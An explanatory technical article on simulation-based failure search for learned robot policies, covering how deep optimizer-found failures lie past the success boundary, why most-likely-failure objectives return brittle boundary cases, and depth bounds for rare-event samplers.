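# Optimizer-found robot failures and brittle decision boundaries

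## Failure search for robot policies and what makes a failure brittle

Failure search is the use of an algorithm to find simulated situations in which a robot fails at its task. Engineers apply it mainly to learned controllers, called policies, which map what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, sometimes touch) to what it does next. A modern policy is usually a large neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights where it will fail. Its makers therefore run it many times and watch, and a simulated run costs far less than a real one. But a simulated failure is mainly useful if the real robot would fail too, and some of the failures the search finds seem to depend on the exact numbers in the simulator, so that the robot succeeds if the object is moved by a millimetre.

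### Searching for a failure

To test a policy in simulation, such as one that controls a robot arm with a two-finger gripper picking a jar off a table, an engineer first needs a scene. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli et al., 2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, defines a scene as a list of objects, each with a position and an orientation, and a task as a scene plus an instruction in words. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov et al., 2026) adds the robot's starting state and a status function that returns 1 if the run met the specification and 0 if it did not. A failure search represents the setup as a row of numbers, the scene parameters, which give the jar's position, weight and slipperiness, the camera positions, and the robot's reaction time. These numbers vary in ordinary use, and a probability distribution over them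 describes this nominal variation.

In each round of the search, an optimizer proposes a batch of scenes, the simulator runs the policy in each one, and a scoring function rates how badly each run went. The optimizer then draws its next batch closer to the scenes with the worst runs. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimizer that samples candidate settings from a Gaussian distribution and shifts and reshapes that distribution as results come in. One of its searches rotated objects. OpenVLA, an open robot policy, failed in 23.5% of unmodified runs, 56% of runs with random rotations, and 83% of runs with rotations chosen by the optimizer. The search allowed any orientation, including knocked-over cups, so many of these failures may not depend on a precise choice of rotation.

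Engineers run such searches for different purposes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often the system fails overall. The most likely failure is the failing scene or disturbance sequence with the highest probability under nominal variation. The choice of search objective strongly affects where the found failures lie.

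### Why the real robot has to agree

An engineer who finds a failure may want to retrain the policy, restrict where the robot can work, or delay a release. That effort is wasted, or at least misdirected, if the failure exists only in the simulator. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) reports that engineers at an industrial robot firm valued Surrealist, a tool that searches for hard obstacle layouts, in large part because the failures it found matched ones they had seen on real robots. The workshop report *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), however, states that the gap between simulation and reality makes faults found in simulation unlikely to occur in the field, though it doesn't quantify this.

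A failure found in simulation can vanish on hardware because of a simulator error rather than a near miss. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited simulated benchmarks and found episodes in which the policy put a can into a basket and the physics engine then threw it out. The engine had computed an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket wall, which were not touching, and removed it in a single 4-millisecond step. In one episode the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. Of 23 failures by one policy on this task, 18 became successes when the researchers replayed the same actions with a cap on how fast the engine could push overlapping bodies apart.

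No real basket would make the can fly out, so this failure would disappear on hardware even if it occurred in simulation from every starting position within ten centimetres. A failure found in simulation can therefore fail to recur on hardware because the simulator is wrong, or because a small change was enough to turn the failure into a success. The first problem requires repairing the physics engine, while the second requires finding a failure that persists when conditions change slightly.

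### Region, boundary and depth

The set of all scene parameters for which the policy fails is its *failure region*. The surface that separates this region from the successes is the *failure boundary*. If the policy or the simulator is random, one scene can both fail and succeed on repeated runs, and the boundary needs a convention. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, puts it where the expected success rate is 50%. (Flips from randomness alone are a separate matter from flips caused by a changed scene.)

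Real policies have sharp boundaries in places. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of a simulated scene at a time, ran the policy ten times at each setting, and kept neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. In one bottle-adjusting task, the policy succeeded every time with the bottle turned to −60° and never at −80°, so there is a boundary somewhere between those angles. When they reran the simulator on the pairs from that test suite, the drops in success changed by only 0.5 to 2 points on average, so luck does not explain them. Because they chose pairs with large drops, the results show that sharp boundaries exist but not how common they are.

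*Depth* is the distance in scene parameters from a failing scene to the nearest succeeding one. The bottle at −80° has a depth of at most 20 degrees. The *failure margin* is how badly the run went, in units of the outcome. Most scoring functions measure some form of margin. Corso and colleagues give two common ones. Miss distance is, for example, the closest approach between two vehicles. Robustness is computed from a formal specification and falls below zero when the system violates it, further for worse violations. A failure can have a large margin and almost no depth. For example, a finger that clips the jar may send it off the table, a miss of half a metre, although a shift of a fraction of a millimetre would have avoided the contact. A failure can also have a small margin and great depth, as when the policy sets the jar down two millimetres outside the permitted zone from every starting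 position on the table.

Whether a failure's depth is large enough depends on how exactly the scene can be rebuilt. The *physical deviation* is the difference between the scene as specified in simulation and the scene as set up and played out on hardware, and it is never zero. *CLIFT* (2026), a report on fine-tuning humanoid policies, notes that nobody can reset a real robot test to an identical state, and that small differences in placement, lighting or wear can change the difficulty considerably. In one example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), the evaluator restored each starting scene by eye, using an image overlay as a guide. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which tested policies on a group of low-cost arms, lists manual reset errors among its uncontrolled factors, and its operators did not record where they had put the objects. Without a record of the deviation, nobody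 can work out whether a vanished failure was shallow.

The *flip probability* of a simulated failure is the chance that physical deviation turns it into a success. A *brittle failure* is one whose depth is small compared with the physical deviation, so its flip probability is high. The claim under examination is that many of the failures that optimizers and rare-event samplers find in simulation are brittle, so the real robot would often succeed in what is meant to be the same scene.

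### The recurrence formula

Suppose the boundary between success and failure is flat near the failing scene, and the scene lies at distance d from it on the failure side. The scene on hardware differs slightly from the original. Only the component of that difference perpendicular to the boundary matters, since moving parallel to the boundary doesn't change the outcome. Let D be that component, positive in the direction of success. The robot fails again exactly when D is smaller than d.

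Now let D follow a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation s. The mean b is the bias: an operator who always sets the jar a little too near the robot, or a simulator whose friction is consistently too low. The spread s covers whatever varies from one attempt to the next. The probability that D stays below d is then

P(failure recurs) = Φ((d − b)/s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The flip probability is one minus this.

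With no bias, a failure exactly on the boundary (d = 0) recurs 50% of the time, compared with 58% at d = 0.2s and 98% at d = 2s. If the hardware is biased towards success by one standard deviation (b = s), the failure at d = 0.2s recurs only 21% of the time. If it is biased towards failure by the same amount (b = −s), that failure recurs 88% of the time.

If the boundary is flat and deviation is as likely to point one way as the other, every failure recurs at least half the time, however shallow it is. Shallowness alone therefore cannot explain a batch of simulated failures that mostly disappear on the robot. Either the deviation is biased towards success, or the failure region is so thin that the scene can leave it on more than one side.

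A similar formula appears in research on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start on the other side of the boundary, from an image that the classifier gets right. If adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel causes errors at a rate μ, a flat boundary must lie at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the image. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error would be about 0.23 away. Several neural networks they tested came close to this relationship. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) also treats the boundaries of state-of-the-art classifiers as approximately flat at close range.

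This gives the flat-wall assumption some support, but the evidence comes from images. A robot's outcome also depends on whether a finger touches an edge, and edges do not produce gently curving boundaries. It is safer to treat the formula as a first estimate and to check in each case whether the boundary is flat over a distance of a few s.

### A toy grasp

An invented example with one scene parameter shows when the formula works and when it fails. The parameter x is the sideways offset, in millimetres, between the centres of the gripper and the jar. The grasp succeeds whenever x is between −6 and 6 mm, except in a strip from 2.0 to 2.4 mm, where one finger catches the jar's rim. When a person sets up the same offset on a real table, the reset error has a standard deviation of 1 mm and no bias.

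Suppose the search reports a failure at 2.0 mm. On the real table, the offset is 2.0 mm plus the error, so the finger catches the rim again only if the error is between 0 and 0.4 mm. The chance of that is Φ(0.4) − Φ(0), or about 16%. An error large enough to carry the gripper past 6 mm would also reproduce a failure, but that happens only about three times in 100,000. A failure found at 6.1 mm recurs unless the error moves the gripper back by more than 0.1 mm, so the chance of recurrence is about 54%. At 8 mm, the error would have to move the gripper back by more than 2 mm to prevent the failure, so it recurs about 98% of the time.

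| Failure found at | Depth | Flat-boundary formula | Actual recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mm | 0 mm | 50% | 16% |
| 2.2 mm | 0.2 mm | 58% | 16% |
| 6.1 mm | 0.1 mm | 54% | 54% |
| 8.0 mm | 2.0 mm | 98% | 98% |

The failure at 2.2 mm, in the middle of the strip, is twice as deep as the one at 6.1 mm, but it recurs far less often because the error can carry the gripper out on either side. At the midpoint of a strip, the probability of recurrence is 2Φ(d/s) − 1, where d is half the strip's width. No failure inside this strip recurs more than 16% of the time, so a search that returned only rim failures would appear, on hardware, to have found almost nothing.

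Whether the strip is brittle depends on how precisely the jar is placed, not on the strip alone. If a fixture holds the jar's position to 0.1 mm, the failure at 2.2 mm recurs about 95% of the time with the same policy and the same jar. Brittleness is a ratio of two lengths, so an engineer can reduce it by finding deeper failures or by setting up the test more exactly. A claim that a failure is brittle is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the robot and the reset procedure. A strip that a careful laboratory reproduces every time may go unnoticed on a factory floor, though it would still cause an occasional dropped jar there.

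### Shallow in one direction, deep in another

Real scenes have many parameters, and a distance that mixes millimetres, grams and friction coefficients means little without a common scale. For judging recurrence, a natural choice is to divide each parameter by the standard deviation of its physical deviation. If the deviations in different parameters are independent, d/s in the formula is then the shortest distance to the boundary in the new units. In the original units, let u be the unit vector that points perpendicularly across the boundary. Then b is the average deviation along u, and s² = uᵀΣu, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the deviations. A parameter that hardly deviates adds almost nothing to s, even if the boundary is very close in that direction.

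Kim's boundary makes a convenient illustration. From simulated runs of a scripted pick-and-place controller, Kim fitted a curve for the friction μ\* at which an object of mass m kilograms has an even chance of success: μ\* = (1.469 + 0.419m)/(3.691 − 1.400m). For a one-kilogram object this gives 0.82. Consider a failing scene with that mass and a friction of 0.80. Raising the friction by about 0.02 would take it across the curve, and so would making the object 36 grams lighter. Anyone with a kitchen scale can rule out an error of 36 grams. Few people know the friction between a rubber pad and a dusty jar to within 0.02. The scene is therefore deep in mass and shallow in friction, relative to what an experimenter controls, and friction would decide whether the failure recurs. (The fitted curve averages over six other parameters and predicts individual outcomes only moderately well, so crossing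 it shifts the odds; it is not a sharp wall.)

Learned policies are also more sensitive to some changes than to others. Yang and colleagues tested π0.5, a widely used general-purpose policy, on two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl. Success stayed at 95% when they scattered the objects within 10 or 20 cm of their usual places, but fell to 62.5% at 30 cm. Success was 85% when they moved the external camera and 60% when they moved the camera on the robot's wrist, and the successful runs clustered where the wrist camera had hardly moved. For this policy, a poorly mounted wrist camera is more likely to turn success into failure than a slightly misplaced object. In *HLO-AMP* (2026), which tested a humanoid that carries boxes, success stayed at 98% of its normal level under pushes three times as strong as in training, but fell to between 65% and 75% when the box's dimensions changed by 30%.

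These are averages over many runs and do not give the depth of any single failure. An experiment gives better evidence of depth when the search alters one kind of parameter and the test randomizes another. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched over object shapes in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*. Their optimizer pulled at a few points on the surface of a USB plug, a bottle or a screwdriver and kept the deformations that hurt the policy most. It scored every shape over a batch of runs with randomized starting poses, so a shape that caused failure from only one starting pose would have scored poorly. Even when they capped the average displacement of the pulled points, the searches cut success by 43% to 61% relative to the original shapes.

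Such a failure is shallow in shape, because a small edit back to the original plug restores success, but deep, or at least broad, in pose, because the policy fails from many starting positions. Which of these matters on hardware depends on how far the real shape and pose deviate from the intended ones. A 3D printer presumably reproduces the shape with an error that is small compared with the edit. The larger error is in where the plug starts, and changing the starting position rarely restores success. When Goel and colleagues printed two of the plugs and ran 40 physical trials on each, the policy's success rate fell from 90% on the original to 22.5% and 55%. A search over pose alone, with the shape held fixed, could have found failures that are shallow in pose and deep in shape.

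## Search objectives whose best answer lies on the failure boundary

Some search objectives lead to shallow failures even when the optimizer works perfectly. Under assumptions that fit many robot tests, the most likely failure has depth zero, so a perfect optimizer searching for it returns a failure on the boundary.

### The most likely failure

Let x₀ be the nominal scene, with the jar in its usual place and its usual weight and friction. The argument assumes that the policy succeeds at x₀, that the probability of a scene falls steadily as the scene moves away from x₀ in any direction, and that the parameters are continuous, so a scene can change by an arbitrarily small amount.

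Take any failing scene x that lies inside the failure region, at a depth greater than zero. Every scene closer to x than this depth also fails. Now move x a small fraction ε of the way towards the nominal scene:

x′ = x + ε(x₀ − x).

If the step is shorter than the depth of x, then x′ still fails, and since it is nearer to x₀ it is more likely than x. So x was not the most likely failure. The same step improves on every interior point, which leaves only the boundary. (If the scenes exactly on the boundary succeed, no single scene is the most likely failure, but better and better answers approach the boundary.)

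Success at x₀ matters because x₀ is the only scene from which no step leads to a more likely one. If the policy fails there, x₀ is the most likely failure, and it may lie deep inside the failure region. The premise about probability can be weaker, since it is enough that the distribution has no peak or plateau inside that region. If a warehouse keeps jars in two usual places and the policy fails at one of them, the most likely failure may be that place, many centimetres from any success. If every scene in the tested range is equally likely, all failures tie, and the objective does not favour the boundary.

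Where the premises hold, the result does not depend on the choice of units, because a depth of zero is zero on any scale. If the boundary is flat and the physical deviation is unbiased, a failure at zero depth recurs half the time; otherwise the rate can be lower. In the toy grasp, suppose the sideways offset in ordinary use follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 mm. The most likely failure is at 2.0 mm, on the near edge of the strip where a finger catches the rim, and it recurs on the real table only 16% of the time. The failures beyond 6 mm are slightly more probable taken together (4.6% of grasps, against 4.1% for the strip), and those at 8 mm recur almost every time. The search still returns the failure at 2.0 mm, because that offset is about six times as likely as an offset of 6 mm.

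### Adaptive stress testing and the design point

Adaptive stress testing is a search method built on this objective. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, to find likely ways for two or three planes to come dangerously close. The search chooses a disturbance x_t at each time step t, such as a gust or a pilot's response, and solves

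maximize ∏ p(x_t | s_t), subject to s_end ∈ E,

where s_t is the state of the simulator, p is the probability density of the disturbance in that state, and E is the set of failure states. The whole sequence of disturbances plays the part of the scene x.

Lee and colleagues express the problem as a reward for reinforcement learning. A run receives a fixed bonus if it ends in failure and otherwise a penalty equal to the miss distance, which guides the search towards failure. Every other step receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so adding these rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The bonus is the same for a near miss just inside the limit as for a head-on collision: "We do not distinguish between varying degrees of a failure." After finding a failure, the search only tries to make that failure more likely, which under the three premises pushes it towards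 the boundary.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two good reasons to search for the most likely failure. Its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure, and it can reveal a way of failing that engineers can then address. Both reasons hold even if the failure does not recur when someone rebuilds the scene.

Whether the optimum must lie on the failure boundary depends on the exact form of the score. One objective that Corso and colleagues describe behaves like adaptive stress testing. It counts only the safety cost while a run succeeds and only the likelihood once the run fails. They also describe a blended objective that minimizes the safety cost minus a weight λ times the likelihood, which does not force the optimum onto the boundary. If the cost keeps falling as failures get worse, a small λ allows the optimum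 to lie well inside the failure region, while a large λ can put it at a likely scene with no failure.

Structural engineers arrived at the same construction much earlier. To estimate the probability that a structure fails when its loads and strengths vary at random, they convert those variables to independent standard normal ones, so that probability density depends only on distance from the origin. The *design point* is the failing point nearest the origin, a definition that *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) traces to Hasofer and Lind in 1974. If the failure boundary is nearly flat, the failure probability is about Φ(−β), where β is the design point's distance from the origin (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023, *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*).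 A β of 3 gives a failure probability of about 1 in 740.

The formula replaces the failure region with everything beyond a plane that touches the boundary at the design point. The calculation needs the position of the boundary, so a point of depth zero is exactly right for it, and nobody has to test a real bridge there. The same point is a poor choice when a robot engineer takes the most likely failure to the laboratory as a test case.

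Which failure is most likely also depends on how the engineer parameterizes the problem. A density over friction and the corresponding density over the logarithm of friction generally peak at different friction values, so two engineers with the same data can get different most likely failures. If the premises hold under both parameterizations, both failures still lie on the boundary.

### Smallest changes and first violations

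The same argument applies, without probabilities, when an engineer searches for the smallest change to a succeeding scene that makes the policy fail. From any failure inside the region, a small step back towards the original scene gives a smaller change that still fails, so the best answer lies on the boundary. When nominal variation is Gaussian and the engineer measures distance in matching units, this objective is identical to finding the most likely failure.

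However, a small change from the nominal scene is not the same as a small depth. If a policy tolerates every displacement of the jar up to 20 cm and fails at all larger ones, the smallest failing change is 20 cm, but its depth is zero.

Many searches stop at the first failing scene. Suppose such a search starts from a success and changes the scene by at most h at a time. The scene just before the failure succeeded, so the failure's depth is at most h. An engineer who slides the jar outwards one millimetre at a time until the grasp fails will report a failure at most a millimetre deep, even if the policy fails over the rest of the table. If a search instead draws its scenes from all over the table, its first failure can lie anywhere in the failure region.

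Stopping each run at its first violation caps the failure margin but does not change the depth. Lee and colleagues end a simulated run as soon as it reaches a failure state, so the state can overshoot the limit only by as much as it changes in the last time step. If a jar slides at 0.2 metres per second and the simulator checks it 20 times a second, the recorded miss is at most 10 mm, even if the jar would later have fallen off the table. A batch of narrow misses from such a search is therefore not evidence of brittle failures.

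### Searching for the boundary on purpose

Some tools search for the failure boundary itself. DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella (2020) present in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, evolves pairs of similar inputs until the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. One of its two objectives rewards pairs that differ from those already found and whose members are close together. The other multiplies the members' performance scores, which are positive for correct behaviour and negative for failure. Once the product is negative, the tool replaces it with −1, so a worse failure does not improve the result. When two pairs are very alike, the tool keeps the one with the closer members. The failures it finds are therefore no farther from the boundary than the distance between the two members.

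Riccio and Tonella used DeepJanus to test a well-trained and a poorly trained version of a lane-keeping system for a simulated car. Only 1 of the 142 failing roads it found for the well-trained car met the American guideline on how tightly a road may curve, compared with 56 of 229 for the poorly trained car. The failure boundary lies mostly outside the range of legitimate roads for the well-trained car, but partly inside it for the poorly trained one. All of the failing roads are close to a boundary, so how far they lie past it hardly distinguishes the two cars. An engineer can learn where the boundary lies from the whole set of roads without expecting any particular road to make a real car fail.

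The usual argument for testing near the boundary is that we learn little from tests with predictable outcomes. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model that predicts a failure probability f for every scene, and one of its rules for choosing the next test favours scenes where f(1 − f) is large. This value is 0.25 where failure is as likely as success and 0.09 where the model gives either outcome a 90% probability. The rule initially favours likely parts of the boundary and gradually spreads out to the rest. Another rule samples from the whole predicted failure region in proportion to nominal probability, so the same search also returns failures that need not lie near the boundary.

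Kim's *ROBOGATE* targets a zone around the boundary. Kim first ran a scripted controller in 20,000 scenes spread evenly over the parameter ranges, half with a Franka arm and half with a UR5e. Kim then ran 10,000 more Franka scenes in a zone meant to have success rates between 30% and 70%. To find this zone, Kim divided each continuous parameter's range into ten bins, kept the bins with success rates between those limits, and sampled where the resulting ranges overlapped.

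The second stage succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the Franka in the first. Kim takes this as confirmation that the method found the transition zone, but the second stage's coverage of the zone was 31.1%, below the roughly 40% Kim expected from uniform sampling within the narrowed ranges. One likely reason is that the bins average over all the other parameters. A friction bin can have a 50% success rate because half its scenes are easy and half are nearly impossible, with few near the boundary.

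Kim's risk model predicted failures slightly better when fitted to both stages than when fitted to the first stage alone. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random failing scene as riskier than a random succeeding one, rose from 0.754 to 0.780. But the model fitted to both stages also had twice as many Franka runs to learn from, so the gain may owe little to where those runs were. Kim plans 500 physical runs and reports none so far. The method does not ensure that each of the 3,615 failures from the second stage is shallow, and Kim did not measure their depth.

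*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) compares boundary sampling with an alternative for learning readable rules about when a system fails. For example, a rule might state that an autopilot misses its altitude if the pilot holds the nose down with almost no throttle. One boundary method fits a decision tree to the results so far, finds the thresholds that separate passing from failing tests, and draws new tests within 5% of them. Another fits a straight-line boundary and picks the candidate test closest to it.

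Both did significantly worse than a method that samples the whole input space and predicts most of the outcomes with a fast statistical model. Rules learned from that method's data were 83% accurate on average. The method also runs the simulator mainly near the boundary, so the result doesn't show that boundary runs are uninformative. Negative scores mean failure, so if the model predicts a score of 8 with an error of 2, the method records a pass without running the test, but if it predicts −1 with the same error, the method runs the test. Its advantage is that its rules are also learned from cases well inside the pass and fail regions, which a set of boundary cases leaves out.

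Boundary pairs can also be used to check a simulator. Zhang and colleagues compare the change in success rate across each pair in a reference simulator with the change in a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot would see. They score whether the two changes have the same direction and how much they differ in size. A pair that straddles the boundary is a demanding test because the change can disappear if the boundary is slightly misplaced in the world model. The same sensitivity makes the failing half of the pair a poor choice for a hardware demonstration.

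### When the premises fail

A policy can fail even in the nominal scene. Kim also ran seven general-purpose learned policies on 68 scenes, 20 of them nominal, and all seven failed in every scene. One, a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded 97.65% of the time on LIBERO, a benchmark that runs in a different simulator. For such a policy, the most likely failure is the nominal scene, and there may be no success near it. Kim argues that the software did not cause the failures, since the scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenes. But that controller presumably doesn't rely on camera images, so the test doesn't rule out a fault in how the images reached the learned policies. Whatever the cause, a search for the most likely failure would not have ended at a boundary.

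Random outcomes can move the search's answer off the boundary and into the region where the policy usually succeeds. If the policy fails one run in a hundred at x₀, a search that accepts a single failed run as proof will eventually return x₀.

Some parameters in Kim's scenes are discrete, including the number of obstacles and the object's shape (box, cylinder, sphere or irregular). If a policy cannot grip spheres at all, the most likely failure among the sphere scenes is a sphere in the usual place with the usual weight, and moving it will not produce a success. If spheres are common enough, this is also the most likely failure overall. The boundary argument still applies to each shape separately, provided the policy succeeds with that shape when the other parameters have their usual values.

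A real optimizer also stops before it has found the best answer, which matters for the search of ACAS X. Because the simulator hid its internal state, Lee and colleagues had the search choose seeds for the random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search could not take the small step on which the proof depends. It returned the most probable failing sequence among those it sampled within a fixed number of iterations. That sequence may lie some way inside the failure region, and the objective alone does not determine how far. Koren and colleagues also warn that adaptive stress testing can settle on a local optimum. A true local optimum also lies on the boundary, since the small step would improve any interior point.

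The argument still holds when there are several separate failure regions. Each region has its most likely point on its edge, and the search reports the most likely one it finds. It may miss a small region, however. Gerasimov and Vořechovský's method divides the parameter space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with a tested scene at each corner, and treats a triangle as safe if all its corners succeed. They acknowledge that a small failure region can go unnoticed inside a triangle treated as safe.

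When disturbance sequences are long, the most likely failure can look unlike anything that would happen in practice. Suppose a run has 50 steps, each with one standard normal disturbance, and fails if their sum exceeds three standard deviations of that sum, or about 21. The most likely failing sequence is 50 equal nudges of about 0.42 in the same direction. It lies on the failure boundary, because shrinking any nudge prevents the failure. But its distance from the undisturbed sequence is only 3, while an ordinary random sequence of this length lies about √50, or 7, away, so its disturbances are smaller overall than ordinary noise. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) similarly argues that it makes no sense to concentrate a failure probability calculation around the design point (the most likely failure) when most of the probability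 lies farther out.

Small choices in how the score is defined can then change which failure the search finds. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian in runs of up to 50 steps. As a stand-in for likelihood, they penalized each disturbance by its distance from the expected one, scaled by the usual spread. Fifty disturbances of 0.42 would therefore get the same total penalty as a single disturbance of 21. Under the Gaussian probabilities, the 50 small disturbances are more likely by a factor of about e²²⁰. An engineer would learn very different things from the two sequences, even though both are on the boundary.

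Koren and Kochenderfer also drew the starting positions and speeds from uniform distributions, and their reward has no term for how likely a start is. For any given start, the search still favours the smallest disturbances that cause a collision. If the car hits the pedestrian from some starts with no disturbance, those starts all receive the same reward, so the reward does not steer the search towards the edge of that set.

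### Which objectives force a boundary answer

| Search objective | Does the best answer lie on the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Most likely failure | Yes, if the nominal scene succeeds, parameters are continuous and the distribution has no peak or plateau inside the failure region |
| Smallest change that causes failure | Yes, if parameters are continuous |
| Closest pair of a success and a failure | Yes, by construction |
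| First failing scene on a path from a success | To within the length of the last step |
| Blend of severity and likelihood | Not necessarily; it depends on the weight |
| Any failure | No |
| Failures sampled in proportion to their probability | No |
| Worst failure | No, if the score keeps changing past the boundary |

The last row covers many of the searches that engineers run on robot policies. Lee and colleagues note that existing falsification methods look for the failure with the lowest robustness, meaning the worst violation of the specification, while theirs looks for the most likely failure. The shape search by Goel and colleagues also looked for the worst failures, because it capped how far the optimizer could deform an object but did not ask for the smallest harmful deformation. Maximizing damage within a limit does not reward stopping where failure begins, and it often rewards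 going all the way to the limit.

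## How far rare failures lie past the boundary

Some tools sample failures in proportion to their probability under nominal variation. If the scene parameters are roughly Gaussian and failures are rare, nearly all the sampled failures lie only a short way past the failure boundary compared with the parameters' ordinary spread, even though the sampling objective doesn't explicitly favor the boundary. Whether these failures are also brittle depends on how that spread compares with the reset error.

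### How the samplers work

The simplest sampler, plain Monte Carlo, draws scenes from nominal variation, runs the policy in each one and keeps the failures. Each kind of failure appears in proportion to its probability under nominal variation, but a good policy produces few failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, or about once every 2,800 runs. When N runs are used to estimate a failure probability p, the relative error is about 1/√(Np), according to *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015). Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or 280,000 runs for this robot.

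Importance sampling draws scenes from a distribution that produces more failures and corrects for this with weights. The weight of a scene is its nominal probability density divided by its density under the new distribution, so a failure that turns up ten times too often counts for a tenth. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) shows that the ideal choice is the nominal distribution restricted to the failure region. Every weight then equals the failure probability p, and a single run gives the exact answer. But writing down this distribution requires already knowing p, as *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) also notes, so practical methods approximate it.

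The cross-entropy method uses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians. It runs a batch of scenes, selects those that failed or came closest to failing, fits the distribution to them using their weights, and draws the next batch from the fitted distribution. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) describes this as learning the best importance sampling distribution step by step. The choice of family limits how good the fit can be. For example, a single Gaussian covers two separate failure regions badly.

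Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed for buildings and bridges in earthquakes, reaches the failure region in stages. The engineer might start with 1,000 random scenes and keep the 100 with the worst scores. The algorithm then takes small random steps from those 100 until it has 1,000 scenes again, rejecting any step to a scene that scores better than all 100. It also rejects some steps towards less likely scenes, so the failures it finally reaches are in roughly their nominal proportions. Each stage reaches scenes ten times rarer than the stage before, so a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about three stages.

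This works if worse scores lead towards the main failure region. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed cases where they don't. In one, the first of two variables is normally distributed, and the second is normal up to 3.5 standard deviations but has a much heavier tail beyond that. The samples moved towards failures along the first variable, although the most likely failure was in the heavy tail of the second. Separate failure regions cause a similar problem (*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, 2025). A sampler that misses a region with much of the failure probability tends to give too low an estimate (*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, 2026).

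Samplers still have an advantage over optimizers, which tend to converge on one failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives this reason for training a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce many different disturbance sequences that lead to failure.

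An engineer who wants laboratory test cases should check whether the sampler's failures are still weighted. For their robot-arm tasks, He and colleagues trained a model to predict the risk C of each candidate force, from 0 to 1. When any candidate looked risky enough, they chose among all the candidates in proportion to exp(3C), which makes the riskiest force up to 20 times as likely as the safest. Failures collected this way may well lie deeper past the boundary than ordinary ones. They then resampled their training data by weight to bring it back towards nominal proportions. The bound on depth derived next holds only for failures in nominal proportions.

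### A bound on depth

If each scene parameter is divided by its standard deviation in ordinary use, depth past the boundary is measured in standard deviations. We assume the scaled parameters are independent standard normal variables. We define β by p = Φ(−β), where p is the failure probability, so β is 3.09 when p is 1 in 1,000, and the policy succeeds with probability Φ(β).

Now widen the set of successes by a distance ε, adding every failing scene that has a success within ε of it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues state and use for image classifiers, gives the least probability that the widened set can have:

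P(within ε of a success) ≥ Φ(β + ε).

The scenes left over are the failures deeper than ε, so

P(failure deeper than ε) ≤ 1 − Φ(β + ε) = Φ(−β − ε).

This is true for a failure region of any shape, in any number of dimensions, and for any policy. Among all sets with the same probability, those with a flat boundary gain the least probability when widened. A flat boundary therefore leaves the most probability deep inside the failure region, and it meets the bound exactly.

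Dividing by p gives the largest possible share of failures deeper than ε. Adding up that share over all depths gives the largest possible mean depth:

mean depth ≤ φ(β)/Φ(−β) − β,

where φ is the standard normal density. Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, obtain the same figure for a flat boundary by another route. They calculate that the average failure lies φ(β)/Φ(−β) from the nominal scene, while the boundary is at β.

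| Failure probability | β | Mean depth, at most | Share deeper than one standard deviation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 11% |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 0.28 | 2% |
| 0.000001 | 4.75 | 0.20 | 0.4% |

Rarer failures lie closer to the boundary because the normal curve drops by a larger factor with each step away from its center. At 3.09 standard deviations from the nominal scene, going one standard deviation farther makes a scene about 36 times less likely. Most failures in a random sample therefore lie just past the boundary. The effect is much weaker for a policy that fails half the time, and many general-purpose robot policies still fail far more often than once in 1,000 runs.

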